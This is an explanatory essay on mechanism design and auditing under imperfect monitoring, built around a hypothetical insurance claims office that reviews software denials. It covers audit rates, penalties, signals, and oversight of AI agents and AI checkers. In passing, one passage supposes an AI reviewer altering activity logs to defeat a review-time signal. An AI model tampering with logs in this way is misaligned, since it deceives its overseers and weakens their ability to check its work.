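# Incentive compatibility and imperfect monitoring in the organisational governance of automated decisions

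## What an organisation cannot see and why incentives matter

Rules are incentive-compatible when each person, firm or system under them does best for itself by acting as asked and reporting truthfully. Such rules matter most under imperfect monitoring, where the rule-maker sees only some of what the others do, or only noisy signs of it. Both ideas come from economics, mainly from mechanism design (the study of how to write rules for people who know things the rule-maker does not) and contract theory (the study of agreements between people with such private knowledge). They apply to any organisation that lets software decide, or help decide, who gets a loan, a benefit or an insurance payment, because the organisation soon makes more decisions than its staff can review.

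In economics, the principal is the party that sets the rules and wants the work done well, and the agent is the party whose work the principal cannot fully see. *The Economics of Agency* (Arrow, 1984) describes the basic set-up. The principal first fixes a rule that ties the agent's pay to whatever the principal will be able to observe, and the agent then chooses an action that affects them both. The agent may be an employee, a supplier, an auditor or an AI agent, meaning software that acts on its own.

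### The claims office

Consider a hypothetical insurer whose software denies 10,000 claims a month. Before a denial takes effect, a staff reviewer must open the file, read the policy and check whether the software got it right. The insurer has 20 reviewers, so each receives 500 denials a month, or about 24 every working day. A reviewer can confirm a denial without reading anything, and the record will look the same as if they had checked it. To find out whether reviewers are checking, the insurer can audit, which means having someone examine a finished case for signs that the reviewer did the work.

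| Quantity | Symbol | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Effort a reviewer saves by skipping one check | g | 4 euros |
| Cost to the office of one audit | | 60 euros |
| Chance that an audit flags a check the reviewer skipped (detection rate) | d | 0.5 |
| Chance that an audit flags a check the reviewer did (false-positive rate) | f | 0.02 |
| Most that a reviewer can lose when flagged (penalty) | F | 200 euros |
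| Value to the office of exposing one skipped check | | 1,200 euros |

Auditing every denial would cost 600,000 euros a month to verify checks that take 40,000 euros' worth of effort. It would still miss half of the skipped checks, and if every reviewer had worked properly, it would wrongly flag about 200 cases. Delegation saves work only if the principal accepts not seeing some of what the agent does. Dowding and Taylor (2024), in *Algorithmic Decision-Making, Agency Costs, and Institution-Based Trust*, illustrate this with a car mechanic: a customer who could watch every step of the repair might as well do it alone, and even a skilled engineer depends on the mechanic to look under the bonnet.

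The reviewer is one link in a chain of principals and agents. An outside vendor or an in-house team built the software and knows its weaknesses. A manager sets the reviewers' targets and tells the board how well the checking is going, so the manager is the reviewers' principal and the board's agent. An auditor, perhaps from a firm the office itself pays, examines the results, and the office cannot easily see how thorough the auditor was.

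Increasingly, no one reviews the software's decisions. Dowding and Taylor use a common classification in which humans are "in the loop" when the software recommends and a person decides, as in the claims office. They are "on the loop" when the software decides and a person can override it, and "out of the loop" when nobody can override it case by case. Taking people out of the loop shortens the chain, but the office still has to find out whether the decisions are good. Dowding and Taylor treat the algorithm as an agent, in the limited sense that its decisions can differ from what its user wants.

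### Hidden action and hidden information

Arrow divides these problems into two kinds. In a hidden-action problem, the principal cannot see what the agent did and cannot infer it from the result, because the result depends partly on chance. Whether a reviewer did the check is a hidden action. Many of the software's denials will be correct whether or not anyone reads the file, so a correct denial is weak evidence that the reviewer checked it, and even a careful reviewer will sometimes miss a wrong one. If every skipped check produced a visible error, the office could infer effort from the results and would not need audits.

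In a hidden-information problem, the agent knows something that the principal does not, so the principal may see the action and still be unable to tell whether it was the right one. Suppose the software denies a claim for water damage, and the reviewer finds a plumber's note in the file suggesting that the policy covers the cause. If the reviewer confirms the denial anyway, the office sees the confirmation but not what the reviewer knew.

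Many economists call the two problems moral hazard and adverse selection, though Arrow thought these names fitted only special cases in insurance. Myerson (2007), in his Nobel lecture *Perspectives on Mechanism Design in Economic Theory*, says the rules have to secure obedience when actions are hidden and honesty when information is hidden. Honesty can leave the agent worse off. Arrow's example is a planned economy, in which factories understate what they could produce because the planner would otherwise set harder targets. Similarly, a reviewer who admits that a simple denial takes three minutes to check may well be given 700 of them to check the next month.

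### The incentive constraint

Rules are incentive compatible when, for every agent,

$$\text{payoff from acting as asked} \;\ge\; \text{payoff from the best alternative}$$

With no audits, checking a denial leaves a reviewer 4 euros of effort worse off than skipping it, so the constraint fails. It holds only if the expected penalty for skipping is at least 4 euros higher than the expected penalty for checking, which depends on how often the office audits and how large the penalty for a flag is.

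The word "best" matters because a reviewer has more options than checking and skipping. The reviewer could, for instance, open the file and leave it on the screen for five minutes, or read only the easy cases. A rule that prevents one shortcut can still allow another.

Payoffs also include more than money. Arrow observes that doctors fit the theory of agency almost perfectly, since patients cannot judge their diligence, yet doctors' fees do not depend on whether the patient recovers. Professional ethics and reputation provide much of the incentive instead. Some reviewers would check every file even without audits, so the constraint already holds for them.

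The constraint works the same way for honesty, and Myerson gives an example of rules that look fair but fail it. A seller values an object at either 0 or 80 dollars, a buyer values it at either 20 or 100, and each value is equally likely. A mediator asks both for their values and, whenever the buyer's is higher, sets the price halfway between. A seller who values the object at 0 and admits it can expect a profit of 30 dollars. By claiming 80, the same seller trades only with a buyer who values the object at 100, but the price is then 90 dollars and the expected profit is 45, so the seller lies. Myerson shows that better rules can remove the incentive to lie, but even under the best of them, a trade that would have benefited both sides fails to happen one time in twelve.

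We know that no cleverer scheme avoids this cost because of a theorem called the revelation principle. Suppose agents reach some outcome in equilibrium under one set of rules, meaning that each does the best it can given what the others do. Then there is another set of rules that yields the same outcome and under which every agent does best by reporting honestly and doing as asked. The theorem assumes that agents report in confidence to a mediator they trust, and that the principal will stick to the announced rules whatever the reports reveal.

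A designer can therefore consider only honest schemes without missing anything. However, the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Mechanism Design Theory* (2007) warns that rules with a good equilibrium may also have bad ones. Suppose the office audits any reviewer who overrules the software less often than colleagues do. A reviewer who stops checking will stand out if everyone else checks, but nobody stands out if nobody checks, so both situations are stable. *Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents* (Das, Yu and Zhang, 2026) accounts for this risk by assuming that, after the principal commits to an audit policy, the agents settle on whichever equilibrium is worst for the principal.

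### Three ways of seeing too little

"Imperfect monitoring" covers situations that need different remedies. In the simplest, the organisation checks only a sample of its decisions. If the office audits 500 of its 10,000 denials, it learns nothing directly about the other 9,500, but it can audit more of them for 60 euros each.

Noise is a separate problem from sampling. The office's computers may log all 10,000 denials, including how long each file stayed open and how often each reviewer overruled the software, but these records don't directly show whether a reviewer checked a case. A reviewer who had a file open for six minutes could have been reading it carefully or talking on the phone. Logging more cases this way adds little information about any one of them, so the office needs better signals or many observations of the same reviewer. Its audits have both problems, since they cover a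 fraction of the cases and miss half of the skipped checks among those.

Some systems are too complex to understand even when nothing about them is hidden. The office may hold the code, the training data and a record of every calculation, and still not know why the software denied a particular claim. Following the sociologist Jenna Burrell, Dowding and Taylor distinguish this problem from secrecy and from lack of training. A vendor can end secrecy by opening the code to a trusted auditor, which no one can do with a human mind, and courses can reduce technical ignorance to some extent, but neither makes a system of this scale understandable. Dowding and Taylor give the example of ChatGPT, which performs some 175 billion calculations to choose its next word, so even its designers do not know exactly how it works.

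### Commitment and the penalty ceiling

Commitment is the principal's ability to carry out an announced audit plan even when auditing no longer pays. Suppose the claims office's plan works and all 20 reviewers check every file. Each audit still costs 60 euros but finds no skipped check, so a manager short of money has good reason to stop auditing. Reviewers who expect this have reason to doubt the plan from the start, so rules work only to the extent that the principal can credibly promise to follow them.

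Gao, Lu and Yang (2026), in *Audit the Auditors*, model the difference for the oversight of accounting firms. When the overseer fixes the level of verification first, the auditor sees it and works harder in response. An overseer that decides afterwards verifies less when it expects good work, and so loses some of the deterrence. However, in their model the overseer prefers to decide afterwards if it has a sufficiently informative private signal of which audits have failed.

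Promises about how information will be used are just as hard to keep. In *Mechanism Design with Limited Commitment*, Doval and Skreta (2018) study a principal who can bind itself for the current period but not for later ones. An agent who reports truthfully now gives the principal information it is free to use later, so the agent may prefer to lie, like the reviewer who fears a longer queue. Their solution treats how much the principal learns as part of the design, so the rules may deliberately limit what it learns.

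The penalty ceiling is the most that an agent can lose when flagged. Law, wages or fairness set it, and in the claims office it is 200 euros. Without a ceiling, the office could satisfy the incentive constraint at almost no cost by auditing a few denials a year and threatening a ruinous penalty. The ceiling rules this out, so the office has to pay for more audits. The ceiling is still justified because audits flag two of every hundred properly checked cases, so an agent who did the work can be penalised.

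Myerson gives an example of how a low limit on what a manager can lose can stop a worthwhile project. The project needs 100 of capital and returns 240 if it succeeds. It succeeds half the time under a diligent manager, and a quarter of the time under one who abuses the position for a private gain of 30. Nobody can see which kind of manager is in charge. If the manager owns nothing, failure costs the manager nothing, so the only incentive to be diligent is a reward for success. That reward must be at least 120, so that the extra one-in-four chance of earning it is worth at least 30. A diligent manager then earns 60 on average. But the project yields an average of only 20 above its capital, so the investors would lose 40 and will not fund it. They break even only if the manager can put up 40, to be lost if the project fails.

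### Why checking becomes the scarce resource

Everything so far would apply to clerks with paper files. Automation changes the proportion between the work that gets done and the work that anyone can check. Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, offer a model of that change (AGI is artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that matches people across most tasks). Every task in it has two costs. The cost of automating the task falls as computing power and recorded knowledge grow. The cost of having a person verify the result is

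$$c_H = \frac{w \times t}{S}$$

where *w* is the expert's wage, *t* is the time before an error would come to light, and *S* is the expert's stock of experience. Computing power does not appear in it. Firms automate a task once that costs less than the wage, and they can afford to verify it only while $c_H$ stays below a budget, the most they will pay for assurance.

In the simplest version of the model, the share of tasks worth automating rises in proportion to computing power until it reaches 100%. Doubling computing power would raise that share from 40% to 80%, for example, but would not change the share that anyone could afford to verify. Catalini and colleagues call the difference between these shares the measurability gap. The danger lies in tasks that are cheap to automate but too expensive to verify. Firms may use AI for them anyway, since much of the harm falls on others.

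In the claims office, software that denies 10,000 claims this month could deny 100,000 next month at little extra cost. If each reviewer can check 500 a month, checking them all would take 200 reviewers instead of 20. The time *t* is also long, because a wrong denial may surface only when the claimant appeals. Catalini and colleagues make the same argument about AI agents, that a person who can judge one agent's output may understand the output of a hundred equally well but run out of hours to check it. They conclude that organisations will have to sample and ration their checks. They expect the shortage of checking capacity to get worse, because people learn to verify by doing routine work, which automation takes away first.

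Catalini and colleagues assume the wage, the verification budget and the growth of computing power in their model; they do not estimate them from data. The scarcity of checking is also partly built in, because computing power cannot lower $c_H$. They consider the objection that AI can check AI, which would make checking cheaper too. They answer that a checker with the same blind spots as the system it checks will approve the same mistakes, so more work will count as verified while real errors pass. That is plausible, but they also assume a number for how far the errors coincide, and much of the conclusion depends on it.

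They also accept that some results, such as mathematical proofs, are easy to check however hard they were to produce. A claim denial is harder to check, because the surest way to find out whether it was right is to read the file again, which is the work the office was trying to avoid.

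## Choosing what to measure and reward

Since the claims office cannot re-read every file, it has to judge its reviewers by measures that are easier to collect. It could log how long each file stayed open, how often a reviewer overruled the software, how many of the reviewer's denials were later overturned on appeal, and how often audits flagged the reviewer's work. It then has to decide which of these should affect pay, promotion or sanctions.

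### The informativeness principle

Holmström (1979), in *Moral hazard and observability*, proved the informativeness principle, which states that a signal is worth using if and only if it adds to the evidence the principal already has about what the agent did. The principle depends on the agent's dislike of risk. When pay varies for reasons outside the agent's control, the principal has to offer a higher wage to compensate, so the variation is justified only if it strengthens the agent's incentives.

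Holmström's Nobel lecture, *Pay For Performance and Beyond* (2016), gives a simple version in which the agent either works (H) or shirks (L). If the principal sees two signals, *x* and *y*, the best pay *s* for an agent who is meant to work satisfies

$$\frac{1}{u'(s(x,y))} = \lambda + \mu\left[1 - \frac{f_L(x,y)}{f_H(x,y)}\right]$$

*u′* is the value the agent puts on one more euro. It falls as pay rises, so the left side rises with pay. The constant λ sets the general level of pay, high enough for the agent to take the job, and μ is positive and reflects how costly it is to secure effort. The fraction is the likelihood ratio, which is the chance of seeing these signals if the agent shirked divided by the chance if the agent worked. When the ratio is 1, the evidence is neutral and the agent gets the base wage. Above 1, the signals suggest shirking and pay falls, and below 1, the agent earns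 a bonus. If *y* does not change the ratio, it should not affect pay.

Holmström uses the example of burglary insurance. Suppose good locks make a break-in less likely but don't affect how much the burglars take. The insurer should then charge a fixed deductible for any break-in and cover the rest of the loss, because the size of the loss is no evidence of how good the locks were. Similarly, unless reviewers take more care over large claims, wrongly denying a claim for 30,000 euros is no stronger evidence that a reviewer/didn't read the file than wrongly denying one for 300, so a penalty that grew with the size of the claim would mostly punish reviewers for bad luck.

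The principle also implies that even a very noisy signal has some value if it is free to collect. The principal can give the signal a weight small enough that the added risk is negligible while the incentive still improves. Holmström adds that the result does not show how much a signal is worth, which matters when an audit costs 60 euros. The principle is also weaker when penalties are limited. Chaigneau, Edmans and Gottlieb worked out when a signal has positive value if there is a limit on what each side can lose, and found that an informative signal is not always valuable. For instance, a reviewer who already faces the full 200 euros for an audit flag cannot lose more when the same file also goes badly on appeal.

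### Four signals in the claims office

To compare the four signals, suppose the software wrongly denies 5% of claims, a proper check catches 80% of these mistakes, and 20% of wrongly denied claimants appeal and win. Suppose also that reviewers close within a minute 60% of the files they skip and 3% of those they check. These figures are invented for illustration. The audit figures are the office's usual ones.

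| What the office sees | Chance if the reviewer skipped the check | Chance if the reviewer did it | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| File closed within a minute | 60% | 3% | 20 |
| Reviewer confirmed the denial | 100% | 96% | 1.04 |
| Office lost an appeal | 1% | 0.2% | 5 |
| Audit flagged the file (if audited) | 50% | 2% | 25 |

An audit flag is the strongest evidence here. A clean audit is much weaker evidence because half of all skipped checks also pass (the likelihood ratio is 0.5/0.98, or about 0.5). Under the formula, pay therefore falls sharply after a flag and rises only slightly after a clean result.

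Very short review times are nearly as good, at least at first. Nobody can read a twelve-page file in four seconds, and a principal runs no risk of punishing diligence by penalising a result that a diligent agent could never produce. But once the office penalises quick reviews, reviewers who skip checks will learn to leave files open for longer, and the ratio will fall towards 1. It would fall even faster if the reviewer were an AI agent that could alter the log.

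The override rate can be close to worthless as a measure of good judgement, even if it seems a natural measure of independent judgement. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, studied bail judges in a large US city who could overrule an algorithm's advice on whom to release before trial. They compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate. When judges overruled it, 90% of them did worse than the algorithm would have done, and nearly 70% did no better than chance. The other 10% did better than the algorithm, but the two groups overruled it about equally often and for similar defendants, so a bonus for overrides would have paid them about the same. An override rate of zero over thousands of files would still be suspicious if the software is known to make mistakes, but a reviewer who expects the office to check for that can avoid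 suspicion by overruling a few denials at random.

A lost appeal reflects the quality of the decision more directly, but the claimant may have won with a document that was not in the file when the reviewer saw it. Holmström's 1979 paper describes a similar case, in which a repairman maintains a machine that can also fail because of a part outside the repairman's control. Recording which part failed makes a better contract possible, one that pays the repairman more when that part was at fault. The office could record whether the decisive document was already in the file, which would take little effort and make lost appeals a much better measure.

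Colleagues' results are useful for the same reason. If every reviewer's overrides fall after a software update, the update is the likely cause, and comparing reviewers removes its effect. However, Holmström warns that comparisons can discourage people who work together from helping each other, or lead them to collude.

### When a reward for speed displaces care

The reviewer has had only one task so far, but most jobs involve several, and an accurate measure of one task can do harm by drawing effort away from the others. Holmström and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, modelled this with an agent who divides effort among tasks and earns a fixed wage plus a rate for each measured result. One of their examples was the dispute over paying teachers by their pupils' test scores. Opponents feared that teachers would drill the tested skills and neglect curiosity and clear writing.

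Suppose the office can measure speed exactly and care not at all. As long as the reviewer puts some effort into both, the best reward for a unit of effort on speed is

$$\alpha = B_1 - B_2 \times \frac{C_{12}}{C_{22}}$$

where $B_1$ and $B_2$ are what the office gains from a little more effort on speed and on care. The fraction comes from the reviewer's cost of effort and equals the amount of care lost for each unit of effort added to speed. Say an extra hour of effort on speed is worth 10 euros to the office, an hour of care is worth 12, and each extra hour on speed takes half an hour from care. The right reward is then 10 − 0.5 × 12 = 4 euros an hour, although speed is worth 10 and the office can measure it perfectly. If care were worth 20 euros an hour, the reward should be zero. If working faster somehow made care easier, the fraction would be negative and the reward should exceed 10.

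Holmström and Milgrom also show when a fixed wage is best. In their model of a building contractor, the job is worth nothing without the unmeasured part of the work, and time spent on one part is taken from the other. Any reward for the measured part then draws all the contractor's effort to it. A fixed wage does better, even if the contractor doesn't mind risk, because the contractor is willing to do some work for its own sake and has no reason to favour the measured part.

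That willingness is a strong assumption in the claims office, where each check takes effort that the reviewer values at 4 euros. Flat pay will not make an unwilling reviewer check, and a speed bonus will make skipping checks more attractive. Suppose a proper check takes 20 minutes, confirming a file unread takes two, and the office pays 50 cents for every file closed from a shared queue. Skipping one check frees 18 minutes, enough to confirm nine more files unread and earn 4.50 euros. If confirming those extra files takes no real effort, the gain from skipping a check rises from 4 euros to 8.50, and the office needs an expected penalty more than twice as large to prevent skipping.

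An organisation can encourage care either by rewarding it directly, however poor the measure, or by reducing the reward for whatever competes with it. Rules can help with the second approach. A limit of 30 files a day, for example, would take away most of the profit from rushing. Holmström and Milgrom also suggest dividing the work so that one person has the tasks that are easy to measure and another has the rest. The office could pay some staff by volume for sending letters and checking that forms are complete, and pay those who review denials a fixed salary.

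Holmström and Milgrom cite research on electronics firms, which found that difficulty in measuring individual sales was the best predictor that a firm would employ its own sales staff instead of independent agents. They also point to fast-food chains, where franchisees keep at least 90% of sales while managers of company-owned restaurants typically get no explicit incentive pay. Both patterns match the model's predictions, but neither comes from an experiment, and firms may have other reasons for organising themselves this way.

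### When the truth arrives late, or only for some cases

If the appeals process takes nine months, this year's bonus cannot reflect this year's mistakes. The informativeness principle implies that pay should be delayed until valuable information arrives, and Holmström argues on this basis that chief executives' share options should not pay out too soon. The office could hold back part of each reviewer's bonus until the time for appeals has passed. This works less well for reviewers who expect to leave before then, unless the office still pays them what they are owed afterwards.

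Missing information is harder to deal with. With the figures above, if no reviewer checked anything, the software would wrongly deny 500 of 10,000 claims. The office would learn of only the 100 whose claimants appealed and won, and the other 400 would go undetected. Statisticians call this the selective labels problem, in which the decision helps determine whose outcome anyone sees. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026) gives the example of bail, where a court learns whether defendants reoffend only if it releases them. Cases with known outcomes are rarely typical, so using them alone can mislead.

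Judging reviewers by the number of appeals they lose can make comparisons between them unfair. Two reviewers who skip every check might each pass 25 wrongful denials a month. If one handles claimants who often have lawyers, and a third of those wrongly denied appeal and win, that reviewer would lose about eight appeals a month. The other would lose about one if only one in twenty of their wrongly denied claimants appealed and won. Rewarding low appeal numbers also gives staff a reason to make appealing difficult.

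Assigning files at random lets the office compare reviewers fairly, because each gets a similar mix of claimants. Angelova and colleagues relied on near-random assignment of cases to judges. Lenient judges release defendants whom stricter ones would detain, so their cases help to show what the detained defendants would have done if released. But random assignment does not reveal how many wrongful denials the office makes in total, because some wrongly denied claimants never appeal, whoever reviews their files. To estimate that total, the office needs to re-read a random sample of denials, whether or not anyone appealed. A sample of 400 would estimate a true error rate of 5% to within about two percentage points.

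Statistical correction is limited without such a sample. When a human decision-maker saw things that the records omit, *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) can give only a range of possible answers, and only for certain ways of scoring errors. A single estimate requires assuming that outcomes became visible at random among cases with the same recorded facts. In the claims office, that would mean claimants with similar files are equally likely to appeal whether or not the denial was wrong, which is hard to believe.

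An office that uses AI to fill in the missing answers by judging old denials should have people re-read some of the cases whose AI labels it would otherwise accept, too. *Counting Under Disagreement* (2026) tested a method that accepted machine labels for some administrative texts, sent a selection of the others to human readers, and estimated a total in dollars. The margin of error covered only the texts without accepted machine labels. In 3 of 30 trials under the looser acceptance rule, the method accepted machine labels for every text, so it reported a margin of error of zero even though the labels could be wrong.

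### What patterns of errors can reveal

A regulator or a board may also want to know whether the organisation is pursuing the right aims. Some legal scholars have proposed looking for clues in an error profile, which counts wrongly refused and wrongly granted benefits separately for each social group. Few errors of either kind suggest that the designers took their task seriously, while many of both suggest that they invested too little, unless a better system would cost more than it was worth.

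The proposal is most useful for systems in between. An insurer loses money on a wrongful payment, but the claimant bears most of the cost of a wrongful denial. Software that makes nine wrongful denials for every wrongful payment may therefore reflect the insurer's interests more than its policyholders'. A tilt towards one kind of error can be legitimate. Criminal courts, for example, accept more wrongful acquittals to have fewer wrongful convictions. Under the proposal, a strong tilt would therefore create a presumption in favour of more disclosure, which the organisation could rebut by justifying the tilt.

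Breaking errors down by type within each group can reveal differences that the total error rate hides. Suppose the software makes ten mistakes per hundred claims in each of two groups. In the first group, five are wrongful denials and five are wrongful payments. In the second, nine are wrongful denials and one is a wrongful payment. The second group is worse off, even though the error rates are equal.

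A tilt can come from the designers' priorities, poor information or lack of skill, and these causes are hard to tell apart. In a study of more than 4 million potential pneumonia cases, Chan, Gentzkow and Yu found that radiologists who diagnosed pneumonia more often also missed more cases. *The role of diagnostic skill*, published by Microeconomic Insights, attributes this to less skilled radiologists, who know the harm a missed case can do and so diagnose more patients to be safe, but still miss more. According to SIEPR, the Stanford economic policy institute where two of the researchers are senior fellows, skill accounted for nearly 80% of the variation in missed cases. Anyone who put the high diagnosis rates down to preference alone would have tried to change the radiologists' priorities instead of improving their skill.

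*Identifying Prediction Mistakes in Observational Data* (Rambachan, 2024) sets out conditions under which data on decisions can reveal systematic mistakes. These conditions are necessary because an outsider usually does not know what the decision-maker wanted or knew.

Differences in outcomes between groups may also reflect differences between their cases. Arnold, Dobbie and Hull (2020), in *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Bail Decisions*, used the near-random assignment of judges in New York City to separate discrimination from case differences. They attributed about two-thirds of the gap in release rates between white and Black defendants to discrimination, so the raw gap reflected a real problem but overstated it by about half. Their measure of discrimination included both prejudice and judges' use of race as a statistical guide to risk.

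Measuring an error profile also requires knowing which decisions were wrong. If the insurer investigates suspicious payments but learns of wrongful denials only through appeals, its records will make it look more generous than it is. I would therefore demand an explanation for a lopsided profile, but I would find a balanced one reassuring only if it came from a random sample of decisions.

### How a bad measure shows up in the data

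The clearest sign of trouble is a measure that improves while the thing it stands for does not. Wells Fargo, an American bank, rewarded branch managers for selling more products to each customer and checked their figures daily. Holmström recounts that some managers opened accounts without their customers' knowledge. The number of accounts rose, but the fake ones brought in only about $2.6 million because nobody used them, and the bank paid $185 million in penalties. The equivalent in the claims office would be more completed checks but no fall in the share of wrongful denials in the random sample.

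Improbable jumps are another sign. In Atlanta's public schools, extraordinary one-year gains and losses in test scores prompted an investigation that found cheating at 44 of the 56 schools examined. Timing can also show that people are responding to a target. Salespeople who earn a bonus for reaching a monthly figure delay sales until the next month once they have reached it or know they won't. Paying the same amount for every sale removes that motive, but it doesn't encourage them to do tasks that nobody measures. If the office required files to stay open for five minutes, a cluster of files closed just after five minutes would suggest that reviewers were keeping them open only to meet the requirement.

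The office can also check directly whether a signal still works by auditing files at random and comparing how often the audits flag quick and slow ones. If audits flagged quick files far more often than slow ones when the rule began, but flag both equally often a year later, reviewers have probably learned to leave files open longer than they need to, and the office should stop paying for time.

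## Setting the audit rate and the penalty

Each audit costs the claims office 60 euros, so the office needs to know the smallest number of audits that will keep reviewers checking. Suppose first that the office can announce an audit rate and stick to it. Suppose also that every denial has the same chance *p* of being audited, although an office can often save money by auditing some kinds of case more than others.

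### The deterrence condition

A reviewer who skips a check saves *g* in effort and faces an expected penalty of *pdF*, which is the chance of an audit, times the chance that it flags the skipped check, times the penalty. A reviewer who does the check still faces an expected penalty of *pfF*, because audits sometimes flag good work. Checking is the better choice if the difference between these penalties is at least as large as the effort saved:

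$$p(d-f)F \ge g$$

In the claims office, (0.5 − 0.02) × 200 is 96 euros, so the office must audit at least 4/96 of its denials, or about 4.17%. These 417 audits a month would cost 25,000 euros, compared with 600,000 for auditing every denial. At exactly this rate, reviewers have no reason to prefer checking to skipping, so the office would do better to set a slightly higher rate, such as 4.5%, which would cost 27,000 euros a month.

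| What changes | Lowest audit rate that deters | Audits a month | Monthly cost (euros) | Monthly loss to an honest reviewer from false flags (euros) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 4.17% | 417 | 25,000 | 83 |
| Penalty falls to 100 euros | 8.33% | 833 | 50,000 | 83 |
| Detection rate rises to 0.8 | 2.56% | 256 | 15,400 | 51 |
| Detection rate falls to 0.25 | 8.70% | 870 | 52,200 | 174 |
| False-positive rate rises to 0.10 | 5.00% | 500 | 30,000 | 500 |
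| A speed bonus raises the gain from skipping to 8.50 euros | 8.85% | 885 | 53,100 | 177 |

A more thorough audit can be worth a higher price. If it caught 80% of skipped checks, the office could pay up to 97 euros per audit and still spend less than it does now.

A higher false-positive rate affects honest reviewers much more than it affects the office's costs. If the rate rose from 2% to 10%, audit costs would rise by a fifth, while an honest reviewer would lose six times as much as before. A manager who looked only at the audit budget would miss most of this effect.

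Even at 2%, false flags cost an honest reviewer about 0.17 euros per decision, or 83 euros a month, which amounts to about five wrongful penalties of 200 euros a year. The office could add 83 euros to everyone's monthly pay to compensate, funded by the wrongful penalties themselves. This would not weaken the incentive to check, since reviewers would get the money whether or not they checked. But it works only if the penalty is a sum of money, because a reprimand or a lost promotion hurts the reviewer without raising any money for the office to return.

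The condition assumes that reviewers know the audit rate, care only about their average loss, and face penalties that can add up without limit. A reviewer who skipped all 500 checks in a month would save 2,000 euros' worth of effort and could expect about ten flags, with penalties totalling a little over 2,000 euros. If the law capped deductions from pay at 1,000 euros a month, the reviewer would gain from skipping every check, though not from skipping only one.

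### Becker's case for rare audits and heavy penalties

Since deterrence depends on the audit rate multiplied by the penalty, the office could halve its audits by doubling the penalty. Becker (1974), in *Crime and Punishment*, an essay that first appeared in 1968, shows where this reasoning leads. Becker assumes that people commit an offence when they expect more from it than from other uses of their time. Society then tries to minimise its total loss,

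$$L = D(O) + C(p,O) + b\,pFO$$

where *O* is the number of offences, *D* is the net harm they do and *C* is the cost of catching and convicting offenders. The last term is the cost of the punishments to society as a whole. For fines, *b* is about zero, because what the offender loses someone else receives. For imprisonment it is above 1, because the offender suffers and other people pay for the prison.

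Suppose offenders are risk-neutral, meaning that they care only about the average penalty. Halving *p* and doubling *F* then leaves the number of offences, the harm and the cost of punishment unchanged, but reduces the total cost of catching offenders. Repeating this step reduces that cost further, so the cheapest policy is to catch almost nobody and impose enormous penalties on the few who are caught. The argument is even stronger if offenders dislike risk, because a small chance of a huge penalty deters them more than a larger chance of a modest penalty with the same average.

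With a penalty of 20,000 euros, the claims office would need about four audits a month, at a total cost of 250 euros. Each honest reviewer would still lose an average of 83 euros a month. But roughly once a year, one of the 20 reviewers would lose 20,000 euros for a check they had done properly. The penalty ceiling exists to prevent this, and saving money on audits is a poor reason to lift it.

Becker gives several reasons why a very low *p* may not be best. One is that some offenders may like risk, in which case the chance of being caught deters them more than the size of the penalty. Becker cites estimates for seven serious crimes in the United States in which the probability of conviction usually had a larger effect than the penalty. He infers that offenders like risk, but the data would look much the same if offenders gave little thought to penalties they never expected to face. In either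 case, an organisation that cut its audits and raised its penalties in proportion would see more violations.

Another reason is that judges and juries may be unwilling to convict when the punishment is very severe. Auditors may be just as reluctant to flag a colleague's file. Suppose the office raised the penalty to 400 euros and its auditors became half as likely to flag any file, whether or not the reviewer had checked it. The detection rate would fall to 0.25 and the false-positive rate to 0.01. Since (0.25 − 0.01) × 400 is still 96 euros, the office would need as many audits as before.

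Becker also allows that society may object to very different treatment of people who did the same thing. When audits are rare and penalties heavy, one reviewer can lose a year's savings for skipping checks while another who skipped just as many loses nothing.

Severe penalties for minor violations also make it harder to deter serious ones, a point whose classic source is *The Optimum Enforcement of Laws* (Stigler, 1974). If skipping a check already carries the maximum penalty of 200 euros, a reviewer who skips one faces no further penalty for inventing a phone call with the claimant to cover it up. The office could set the penalty for a plain skipped check at 100 euros and keep 200 for fabrication, but it would then have to audit twice as often, at an extra cost of 25,000 euros a month. Becker's model likewise implies that more harmful offences should carry a higher chance of conviction and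 a heavier punishment.

### When the office cannot commit

Suppose that no one holds the office to its announced plan, and a manager decides each month whether auditing is worth the money. If reviewers skip a share *s* of their checks, a random audit has a 0.5 × *s* chance of exposing a skipped check. Exposing one is worth 1,200 euros, so an audit is worth 600 × *s* euros on average and costs 60 euros.

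If every reviewer checks every file, the manager stops auditing, for the reason given earlier, and the reviewers then all stop checking. When no one checks, an audit brings in 600 euros on average, so the manager audits every file. Skipping a check then adds 96 euros to a reviewer's expected penalties and saves only 4 euros of effort, so everyone goes back to checking.

Game theorists call this an inspection game. Its only equilibrium is one in which both sides act partly at random, each just often enough that the other has no reason to change. The manager is indifferent about auditing when

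$$s = \frac{60}{0.5 \times 1{,}200} = 10\%$$

and the reviewers are indifferent about checking at the same audit rate as before, 4.17%.

The office therefore carries out the same 417 audits on average and pays the same 25,000 euros for them as an office that can commit, but its reviewers skip 1,000 checks a month. If, as in the earlier illustration, the software wrongly denies 5% of claims and a proper check catches 80% of those mistakes, 40 more people a month are wrongly refused payment. The audits expose about 21 of the skipped checks. Exposing them is worth 25,000 euros to the office, which equals the cost of the audits.

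Doubling the penalty does not help, because *F* does not appear in the formula for *s*. Fewer audits are enough to deter reviewers, so the audit rate falls to 2.08%, but reviewers still skip 10% of their checks. The office spends 12,500 euros less on audits but also exposes half as many skipped checks, so it gains nothing. Reviewers are also no better or worse off on average.

To reduce skipping, the office has to make auditing more worthwhile for itself. If an audit cost 30 euros, reviewers would skip 5% of their checks, and if audits caught 80% of skipped checks, they would skip 6.25%. Agarwal, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction*, derive the same kind of equilibrium for two language models, one that solves problems and one that audits the solver.

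These results assume that the manager takes the reviewers' behaviour as given and ignores how today's audits will affect next month's work. They also assume that the office gets no money from penalties. If it kept them, each audit would bring in more, and skipping would fall to about 8%. Doubling the penalty would then reduce it to 6.6%. However, the office would also profit from every false flag, which is a bad incentive for the party that decides who is guilty.

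### Making the audits credible

The simplest remedy is an audit budget that the manager can't spend on anything else. If the board sets aside 27,000 euros a month for 450 audits, cancelling one no longer saves the manager anything, so the manager isn't tempted to stop when the audits find nothing.

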